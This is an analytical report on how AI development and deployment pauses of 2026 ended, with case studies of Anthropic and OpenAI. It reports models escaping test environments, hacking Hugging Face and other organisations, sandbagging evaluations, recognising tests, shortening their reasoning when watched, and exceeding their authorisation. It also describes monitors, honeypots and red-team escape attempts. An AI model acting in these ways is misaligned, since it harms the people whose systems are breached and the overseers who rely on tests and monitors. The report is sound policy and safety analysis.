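# What an AI Deployment Pause Should Wait For: Understanding the Model, a Set Date or a Capability Threshold

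## What a pause is and what it means for one to end

An AI pause is a decision to temporarily hold off on something a developer could otherwise do with a model, such as releasing it to the public, letting employees use it or training it further. One developer can pause alone, several can agree to pause, or a government can impose a pause. A well-known 2023 proposal called for a six-month pause, and several developers did pause in 2026. Whoever starts a pause also has to decide what will end it, and people have given that much less thought.

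Developers first pretrain a model by having it predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Then, in reinforcement learning, they give it tasks and adjust it towards whatever behaviour earns a high score. The result is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computer chips can run the model. Deployment means making the model available for use. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, uses "internal deployment" to mean that only the developing organisation has access. It expects the most advanced systems to be used internally for long periods before release, and that some may never be released.

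### Four kinds of pause

The most familiar kind of pause is a hold on public release. Anthropic began using its Claude Mythos model internally on 24 February 2026 and had still not released it to the public four months later, as AI Futures Notes reported in *Beware delaying public deployment*. During such a hold, employees can still use the model, including for research on its successor, a few chosen partners may get access, and customers keep the older models they already had.

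A developer can also restrict a model's use inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model that works unattended for long periods, after staff saw unwanted behaviour during limited internal use that the existing tests had missed. During the pause, OpenAI trained the model further, wrote new tests from the failures and built a monitor to watch its long sessions. It then restored limited access. The term "deployment pause" properly covers both kinds of hold, on public release and on internal use.

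A training pause stops a model from being made or improved, and is usually partial. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company halted reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026 on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Other research and work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

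An industry-wide halt, in which every leading developer stops building stronger models, remains a proposal. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes on AI risk, points out that people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as before, and researchers could still study them. Developers would separately have to decide what to do with their idle computers. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes a pause in which all computing power goes to serving customers from one in which the power freed from capability research goes to safety research. Two pauses of the same length could therefore produce very different amounts of safety knowledge.

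Advocates of "pacing" want something milder than a halt. In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), Daniel Eth compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto the car. A cap on the computing power for any one training run is a form of pacing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that such a cap would not stop progress even if it were set below the amount used today, since better data and algorithms would still improve the models.

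### Why a finished model is a different problem

A training pause and a deployment pause can follow from the same worry, but in a deployment pause the model already exists. This is a large advantage because people can test the model itself, watch it in limited use and try safeguards on it. During a training pause, nobody can examine the model that the next run would produce, so the evidence has to come from smaller or earlier models. In August, for example, OpenAI used smaller runs to check its safeguards before going ahead with the large one.

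The drawback is that an unreleased model can still do harm. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists three ways this could happen: thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, and the model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's machines. METR adds that training is harder to undo than deployment. A company can end the risk from public or internal use by withdrawing access, but the weights remain, and without strong security they could still be stolen.

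Gan distinguishes two sources of danger. *State hazard* is the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world, and it builds up with every month of use. *Step hazard* is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far ability advances, however long that takes. A training pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard keeps building up. A 1 percent chance of catastrophe per month, for example, adds up to about 11 percent over a year. A hold on public release reduces the part of state hazard that comes from public use, but step hazard continues if the company keeps training.

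AI Futures Notes objects to release-only holds because of this gap. Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to automate its own research, and that model helps build a stronger one. If the first model has bad goals, it can pass them on, and by the time anyone debates releasing the stronger model, the decisive mistake is already months old. The post therefore tentatively recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use. The strength of this objection depends on how much AI research is automated. But even where little is, whether a model has been released is a poor guide to how much risk a pause has removed.

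### The trigger and the end condition

The trigger is the finding or event that starts a pause. The end condition is what must be true for the pause to end, and it can be met while the trigger remains. Suppose a company finishes a model in March, finds that it can break into well-defended computer networks, and withholds it. The trigger is the model's skill at hacking. In September the company releases the model because it now has a filter that blocks nearly all attempts to misuse that skill. The model can still hack as well as it did in March. Withholding a model does not remove its abilities, so if the company had waited for the trigger to disappear, the pause would never have ended. The company could also have ended the same pause on 30 June because it had promised to, or once its researchers could detect a planned break-in from the model's internal activity.

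Company policies tend to be clearer about when a pause starts than about when it ends. Under Meta's safety framework, if a model appears uniquely able to carry out a catastrophic scenario, the company will pause development while it investigates "whether barriers to realizing the catastrophic outcome remain." This provision does not specify how strong those barriers must be for the pause to end. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of such policies, gave Meta 50 percent on its policy for pausing development. It praised the detailed process but noted that Meta does not address withdrawing a model already in use.

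In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, calls halting progress "red-lighting" and approving further steps "green-lighting". He thinks green-lighting is harder than red-lighting between countries, because a joint body could hardly judge whether a new model is safe without seeing algorithms that each country wants to keep secret. He argues that putting off the question of how to green-light is also risky, since it will soon become urgent if the halt cannot hold for long. Older treaties offer little help. Finke, who calls what must be true before limits loosen a "relaxation condition", surveyed eight sets of agreements on arms and the environment and found that they mostly regulate how a country may leave, and that none states criteria for deciding that its purpose has been met.

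### Dates, capabilities and understanding

The simplest end condition is a date, such as 1 January or six months after the pause begins. Whoever sets the date must also decide whether the pause lapses or continues if nobody has made a decision by then. That default determines whether those who want to extend the pause or those who want to end it must make their case. Finke describes a version that ends with a conference where the parties vote on an extension, and sees a use for it as a stopgap while they work out something better.

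A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which different rules apply. A company might release any model below the threshold, but release a model above it only with specified safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways a model can meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skill. The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In September 2026, OpenAI placed its model Astra at that level, the first model to reach it.

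Developers use capability evaluations to test what a model can do. These range from automated question sets to weeks of work by experts who give the model tools and real targets. A success is strong evidence that the model has an ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may have set the model up badly or the model may have held back. 80,000 Hours reports that researchers have caught models doing badly on purpose after working out that a high score would keep them from deployment. This involves evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Testers found that Astra recognised tests about half the time. When a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

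Under the remaining type of end condition, a pause lasts until people understand the model, or can at least monitor it reliably. In an essay of November 2026, OpenAI proposed common limits that developers would not cross until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". Such a milestone is attractive because it concerns what people are unsure of. But "understand" can mean many things, and whoever sets the condition has to choose a meaning that somebody can test.

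Much of the hope for understanding models rests on interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. As a model processes each fragment of text, it produces large arrays of numbers called activations, and researchers search these for patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts. A more modest, practical tool is the activation classifier, which checks activations for signs of trouble. OpenAI runs such classifiers on every fragment of text in its monitored training. A classifier can flag a problem without anyone knowing why the model behaved as it did, so it falls well short of providing an explanation.

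Chain-of-thought monitoring is different from interpretability, though people often mention the two together. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a monitor (usually another AI) reads that text for bad intentions or plans. This works only as long as the model writes down what matters. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra wrote a lot less when told that its reasoning was being read. Interpretability would not depend on the model's own account, which is why some people want it to replace chain-of-thought monitoring.

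All these kinds of evidence can go into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer might argue that a model cannot design a weapon, that filters stop it from helping with cyberattacks, and that monitors would catch it acting on its own, with evidence for each step. Critics can then challenge the weakest step. The stated use matters in a pause because an argument that a model is safe for a few hundred closely watched employees to use does not show that it is safe to release to millions of strangers.

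### Two ways to be wrong

Any end condition can let a pause end too early or last too long. If it ends too early, much of the harm falls on people who had no say, such as the owners of hacked computers or the victims of a weapon that the model helped to build. The developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo the damage already done, and it cannot withdraw a model whose weights it has published. The most extreme outcome is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

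A developer that waits too long loses customers, investors and researchers to rivals that release better models in the meantime. Its users go without a better product, and people who defend computer systems go without a tool that could find flaws before attackers do. Carlsmith adds that some people alive today would miss the benefits of safe advanced AI, and that authoritarian states could gain ground. AI Futures Notes argues that a wide gap between what a company has and what the public can see leaves society less prepared and concentrates power in the company, but concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short run.

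A developer loses revenue every week a pause continues, while the harm from ending it too early is uncertain and falls mostly on others. A company left to decide for itself will therefore tend to end a pause too early. Even so, a decision about when to end one should account for the downsides of waiting.

Finke judges the end conditions of a treaty by four tests: accuracy, verifiability, respect for national sovereignty and precedent in earlier agreements. Sovereignty and precedent matter mainly to states, but accuracy and verifiability apply to any pause. A condition is accurate if it tracks risk, so that it is met when the danger has in fact fallen. It must stay accurate under pressure, because companies with money at stake will try to satisfy its wording whether or not they serve its purpose, and opponents of AI may try to keep the limits in place after the need has passed. A condition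 is verifiable if outsiders can check that it has been met. The more accurate conditions are usually harder to verify. Finke rates a fixed time limit low on accuracy and high on verifiability, and progress in safety research and preparedness high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability. These are one researcher's judgements about a treaty between states, but a single company faces the same trade-off. Anyone can see that six months have passed, but to find out whether a company's monitors now catch what they used to miss, an outsider needs access to the model, the records of its behaviour and the staff who run the tests.

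## What the AI pauses of 2026 waited for

Most of the AI pauses of 2026 ended when a company decided that its security, monitoring or protection against misuse had become good enough. No developer announced a condition that required an interpretability result. The companies described the work they were doing in some detail but rarely stated in advance how good the result had to be, so outsiders could seldom check whether a pause should have ended.

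### Claude Mythos and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos from February to June because it considered the model's hacking skill too dangerous for a broad release. In April it gave a first version, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected companies under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), the aim was to give organisations time to strengthen their defences. Most later pauses instead gave the developer time to work on its own systems.

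In June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to restricted users only and Claude Fable 5, which is built on Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, to the public. Within days the US government suspended both. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way to make a model ignore its safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and said the order was based on a misunderstanding.

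The legal basis was export control. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a directive requiring an approved export licence before any foreign person could use either model. News Anyway, citing an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the requirement applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. The directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and both models went offline worldwide. Export controls were an odd fit for a dispute about whether a model's safeguards worked, because they govern who may receive a technology.

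The suspension ended in stages. In late June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to the company that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models and was withdrawing the controls. (In export control, diversion means a technology reaches people who are not supposed to have it.) He said publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to the public the next day, but Mythos 5 stayed limited to vetted American organisations.

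The controls had lasted 18 days, and neither side said what technical changes had led to the reversal. Anthropic may have fixed the jailbreak, or it may have persuaded officials that the jailbreak mattered less than they had thought. These would be very different reasons for ending a pause, and the public record does not show which applied.

In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, calls the process a "clown show" but welcomes the suspension as a precedent, since nobody can now claim that a government is unable to stop an AI model. His interviewer, Prakash Narayanan, worries that such unstructured regulation looks selective and teaches the industry to mistrust the government. Both points seem right. The government showed that it could stop a model within a day, but it gave the next developer no standard to meet. OpenAI soon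 faced a milder version of the same problem when the government asked it to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners. It complied, but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default."

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed its first pause of the summer, which was on internal access to its long-running model. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a limit in their working environment, but OpenAI wrote that this one often kept trying and looked for ways around the limit. None of the steps the company took before restoring limited access required explaining why the model was so persistent.

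On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The models had escaped from a test environment, and Fortune reports that they also got into four other services. OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon reopened a narrower, more secure way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

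A second trigger came on 7 August, when OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level of cyberattack skill. On 18 August the company gave both triggers as reasons for its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. During the pause it strengthened its research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended its monitoring.

Under OpenAI's new security requirements, code written by a model must run in stronger isolation from other systems, and a break-in at one point must not be enough to give access to the internet. The company applied its strictest requirements to work involving Astra, and much of that work stayed on hold until staff had moved it to the new environments. Safety and alignment research moved first, which is a sensible way to end a pause because that research might make the remaining work safer.

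The monitoring requirements were just as specific. OpenAI had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest, but it now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol use tools. Activation classifiers pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

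Before starting its largest planned training run, OpenAI also wanted "more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs. It started the large run on 28 August, saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI did not say how much evidence of alignment would be enough, either in its August announcement or in its September account of the restart. An outsider with access could have checked whether OpenAI had isolated its systems as promised, but had no comparable way to check whether the company had enough evidence about the models themselves.

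OpenAI also delayed Astra's release while it worked on safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran honeypots, which are tests that offer a model a tempting but forbidden target. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the target in 56 percent of the honeypots that simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but given Astra's evaluation awareness, its perfect record may partly reflect an ability to recognize the tests.

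OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Astra was still at the Critical level, but OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient.

### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have prevented this. For its most capable models, OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and other use that involved tools. Its monitoring caught the incident, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, so a person had to stop it. The safeguards that OpenAI had waited to complete before ending the August pause were therefore only partly effective.

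*What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) examines what OpenAI said it would do before training again. The company promised to verify that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI described its network repairs fairly precisely, but said only "We are addressing these operational gaps" about the failure to stop the run.

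OpenAI also decided not to continue training the model involved and to start a new run instead. Zinner notes that training had already penalised the behaviour without preventing it. A company can repair a network in a few days and then test the repair, but showing that a new model will not try to get out another way is much harder.

The pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents succeeded in several ways and found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down runs. It reported that the agents had found no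 route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors."

This is the closest any of the company's pauses came to a testable end condition, because somebody could rerun the attack and see whether the agents got out unnoticed. But the word "trivially" leaves a lot to the company's judgement, since the next model might still manage a route that takes considerable effort. And OpenAI didn't publish this account until 23 October, more than three weeks after it had resumed training.

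Along with the account, OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models without any internet access until it had adequate safeguards, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports. The company thus replaced a broad pause with a narrower one whose end condition is no more precise. This may still have been a good choice, because the ban reduces the danger that started the pause and lets most of the research continue while the company works on a better answer.

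METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, had also tested OpenAI's defences. On 22 October they said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. This was three weeks after the restart, so nobody outside could consider the findings beforehand. The findings do not show that OpenAI restarted too early, since the company could repair the flaws and had other layers of protection.

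### The model that OpenAI never released

In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its best model, because of the model's behaviour. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

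The hold on that model never ended. On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work with many steps. The new model is also at the Critical level for cyberattacks. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is the company's first public model at the "High" level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI, and that OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters.

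Replacing a model can be better than waiting, especially if its faults come from training. But it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the condition for ending the pause has been met. OpenAI said it held the model back because it fell short of what "the company wanted", which gives outsiders no standard to judge its successor by. They also cannot run GPT-6.1 Astra to see how much better GPT-6.2 Astra follows instructions.

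### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's models had caused incidents too. According to KTVU's list, the company reported in July that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. During the summer Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and some of its training environments.

The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November was different because no incident prompted it. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in an essay that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time, so it moved the start of pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still regards a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing down enough to proceed safely.

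Anthropic said the delay was meant to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. The company has set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It is also replacing some outside software with its own and reviewing its training data. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These substantial commitments make it less likely that the delay is only a gesture.

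The delay will end in January at the earliest, and Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied with its progress by then. This is more cautious than a fixed six-week delay, but Anthropic has not said what would satisfy it. Progress on security is easier to measure than progress on alignment, because a security team can count the repairs it has made and hire people to attempt a theft. "Quality of alignment" could mean better test results, fewer incidents in internal use or a better understanding of the model, and Anthropic did not specify which in its announcement.

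At the same time, Anthropic announced separate holds on finished models, which some news reports confused with the training delay. The company had postponed the general release of some models until it could better detect and prevent misuse, which depends largely on misuse classifiers, automated filters that look for dangerous requests and answers. It had also delayed giving its own employees full access to some models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays costly. Anthropic still launched new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. It also promised to wait 14 days before using new frontier models in research on stronger ones.

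Critics doubted that anyone could verify the training delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when pretraining begins. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement to disguise this, an employee would probably reveal it.

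There is some independent evidence that the delay is real. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had told prospective investors on 26 October, in the document it filed before selling shares to the public, about a delay of "more than a month" to protect the weights. A false statement in such a document can have legal consequences, so the company probably did postpone something. But the filing does not help anyone judge whether Anthropic will be ready to end the delay.

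The delay may also have cost the company less than expected. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may not explain the rise. Even so, investors did not treat a six-week delay as a disaster, which weakens the argument that a company cannot afford to wait that long.

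### Why security came first

The developers mostly waited for things they could build. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, gave the clearest defence of this approach in an interview that Zinner discusses. He regards containment failures as problems that a company can find and fix, and calls the task "as simple as engineering". He also wants developers to spend far more of their effort checking their work. His view explains why the pauses could be short. A company that needs stronger isolation or wider monitoring can assign people to the job and expect to finish within weeks.

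But developers cannot learn what a model will try to do by securing its environment. OpenAI's September incident happened after a round of repairs, and the company then abandoned the model involved even though it could repair the network. Containment also gives little protection once millions of people use a model with internet access. For a public release, the developer has to rely more on the model's own behaviour and on filters and monitors that work outside the laboratory.

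Interpretability played a small part in the pauses. OpenAI used activation classifiers to help decide whether individual runs could continue, but it did not make its restart depend on explaining what they detected. Amodei writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on "how well we can look inside" a model, but neither of Anthropic's two stated purposes for its delay requires a particular interpretability result. Anthropic could use interpretability when it judges alignment in January, but it has not promised to.

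Capability thresholds helped start pauses and determine which safeguards a developer needed, but no model left a pause by falling below a threshold. Dates did not set when pauses ended either, since the only pause with an announced date has only a minimum length.

The developer judged whether its own condition had been met in every case in the table below except the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, where the Commerce Department decided.

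| What stopped | Trigger | What the pause waited for | Length and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Claude Mythos | Hacking skill | Time for organisations to strengthen their defences | February to June; Fable 5 followed with added safeguards |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (US government) | Reported jailbreak | A review of diversion risks; technical grounds unpublished | 18 days; Mythos 5 stayed restricted |
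| Internal use of OpenAI's long-running model | Unwanted persistence | Further training, new tests and a monitor | Over by 20 July; limited access restored |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models | Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical level | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Two weeks; training resumed |
| OpenAI's largest training run | The same | New safety and security requirements | Until 28 August; run started |
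| Release of GPT-6 Astra | Critical cyberattack skill | Safeguards against misuse and unauthorised actions | Several weeks; released on 3 September |
| OpenAI's frontier training and tool use | A model in training reached the internet | Repairs and red-teaming | 11 days; resumed on 1 October, later without internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failure to stay reliably within its authorisation | Better behaviour, with no published level | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |
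| Anthropic's next pretraining run | No incident; a higher internal standard | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment | At least six weeks, to January or later |
| General release of some Anthropic models | Risk of misuse | Better detection and prevention of misuse | No end date announced |

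## Ending a pause on a date

Several of the best-known proposals for pausing AI specify a length of time, though none of the pauses of 2026 ended because a date arrived. Under a pure calendar condition, a pause ends after a stated period, regardless of what anyone has learned about the model.

Suppose a government orders a developer on 1 January to withhold a model for six months. If the order lapses automatically, the developer may release the model on 1 July unless somebody acts to stop it. If the order continues until an official lifts it, 1 July is only the earliest release date. A review date requires the parties to meet and decide, but the order still needs one of these defaults in case they cannot agree. A waiting period applies a fixed term to each new model, starting when the developer finishes it.

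### Why the default matters more than the length

Whether a pause ends or continues by default on its expiry date can affect how long it lasts much more than the length first agreed, though people argue mostly about the length. When the date arrives, the evidence about the model will probably be mixed and the parties will disagree about it. If two governments must both consent to any change and they deadlock, a six-month pause that continues by default could last for decades, while a two-year pause that lapses by default will end after two years.

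The default also changes how people behave before the date arrives. If the pause lapses by default, the developer gains from a slow review and has little reason to hand over evidence early. If it continues by default, an official who fears blame for a disaster can do nothing. Officials may become more reluctant to end the pause the longer it lasts, because developers will have more chips and better methods ready, and officials may fear the jump in capabilities that would follow. They may keep extending the pause for this reason, so one that everyone meant to be temporary could become permanent.

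Anthropic's delay of its next training run continues by default, but Anthropic alone decides when to end it. The default therefore constrains the company much less than it would if an outside regulator had to approve ending the delay.

### The case for a date

The main attraction of a date is that anyone can tell when it has arrived, without access to a developer's records. For the pause to mean anything, though, outsiders must also know that the developer has stopped. They can easily see a public release but not a training run, as Tech Trenches objected in Anthropic's case. Inspectors could check for training runs, and this would be fairly easy because finding out whether a run has started is simpler than finding out whether a model is safe.

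Ending a pause on a date also doesn't require an agreed science of safety. Eli Lifland is a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop and how to slow it down. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects any decision to block a particular model to involve contested judgement, because the science of risk assessment is still so weak. Setting a date avoids most of that argument. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists a temporary pause first, as the simplest option to carry out, and moves to more demanding rules later. Somebody still has to guess how much time is needed, but they can do so once, before a company has a finished model that it badly wants to sell.

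Finally, a fixed term limits the burden of a pause, provided that the pause ends on schedule. A company can plan its products and finances around a 60-day delay, but not around one that might last two months or two years.

For a government, the biggest drawback of a pause may be losing its lead over a rival country. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American developers held back their finished models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have older models to learn from, so the real gap might not shrink. This supports the case for a release date, but ChinaTalk also notes that such delays do not slow the growth of capabilities, because developers keep building models.

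A country that stops building altogether has less time before a rival catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so they do not independently confirm ChinaTalk's estimate. If the figures are roughly right, a leading country could pause alone for several months without being overtaken, but not for several years.

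### The case against a date

The most obvious objection to a set date is that time alone does not reduce the danger. The date can arrive before researchers have fixed the problem, or long after. Supporters can reply that safety researchers learn something in most months, so waiting usually helps. Gan assumes this in his model of AI development, where a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the monthly chance of catastrophe by about 63 percent.

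But Gan chose that rate so that his model would match the AI Futures Project's guess about how much regulation could reduce the danger. Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces it. If people learn nothing during a pause and computing power stays constant, the pause only adds risk in Gan's model, because the world spends longer exposed to the AI model that already exists. The reply therefore works only if people use the time well, and setting an end date doesn't ensure that they will.

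Developers can also keep buying chips, collecting data and refining their methods during a pause, then train a much stronger model as soon as it ends.

By Gan's numbers, a 12-month pause could delay AI progress by only about five months, because a lab's computing power keeps growing while its research is stopped. He considers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which he assumes would take 18 months at full speed. Computing power doubles every six months, and research speed grows with its square root. A lab that pauses for the first 12 months therefore resumes with four times the computing power and works twice as fast as it would have at the start. It can then do the 18 months of work in about 11, finishing after about 23 months instead of 18.

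Better methods would add to the jump. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, a developer with four times the chips and a year of better methods would have the equivalent of 12 times its original computing power. A strict training pause would probably slow this progress, because researchers need experiments to discover which methods work, but a hold on public release would slow it very little.

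A pause can be worthwhile despite this catching up. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start prevents about seven times as much risk later as it adds during the wait, because the lab reaches the dangerous stages with more safety knowledge. But waiting adds more risk as models become more dangerous to have around, and a 12-month pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the total risk. The benefit of an early pause also depends on the assumption that moving twice as fast is only twice as dangerous per month. If danger rises more steeply than speed, a rapid catch-up could cancel the benefit.

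The AI Futures Project suggests that a government could try to prevent the jump by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on inference, which means running finished models to answer requests. This would leave none for experiments, but companies could still buy more chips, so the government would also need to limit the supply of chips during the pause or the size of training runs after it.

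Growing stocks of chips cause a further problem when rival countries agree to pause together. Either country could secretly resume work, and the more chips it has, the sooner it would pass the point where both had stopped. In Gan's example, the time the trailing country would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years. The other country therefore has less time to discover the cheating and respond, so both have to pay for closer monitoring. After 18.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than a country gains from the agreement.

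If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, the agreement would not work even at the start. These figures depend on assumed national interests, so they are not forecasts. They are still a good reason to hold the first review early and to be wary of fixing a term of several years, such as the five years in one treaty proposal, without also controlling the supply of chips.

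### Six months in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 "for at least 6 months". More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed it, according to Nautilus. Developers and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not pause quickly.

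No leading developer announced such a pause, and no government imposed one. Six months would probably not have been enough. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic still had not said how much evidence of alignment they needed before training could go ahead, and shared protocols would have had to set that standard for the whole industry. Six months was only a minimum, and the letter gave no default for what should happen if the protocols were unfinished. The signatories would have had to win the same argument again in September 2023, with less public attention and more impatient companies.

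The Internet Governance Project's *anthropic tries to revive the ai pause* (2026) takes a sceptical view, noting that three years after the letter, people are using AI far more widely, humanity is still here and American unemployment is only 4.3 percent. This is fair evidence against anyone who expected a catastrophe by 2026, but much weaker evidence that the protocols were unnecessary, because models have since become far more capable and developers in 2026 had to work out their safeguards during incidents.

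### A waiting period for every new model

Anthropic took up the idea of a pause again in June 2026 because it was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to build better ones. This already happens to some extent. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). If each new model speeds up work on the next, progress could become too fast for people to supervise.

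Amodei proposes a waiting period after a company finishes a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". For perhaps 60 to 90 days, the company could not use that model to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could extend the period substantially. The company could keep training and keep using its older models for research, so it would lose only the new model's extra help. Unless the agency extended it, the restriction would end without anyone having to approve the model.

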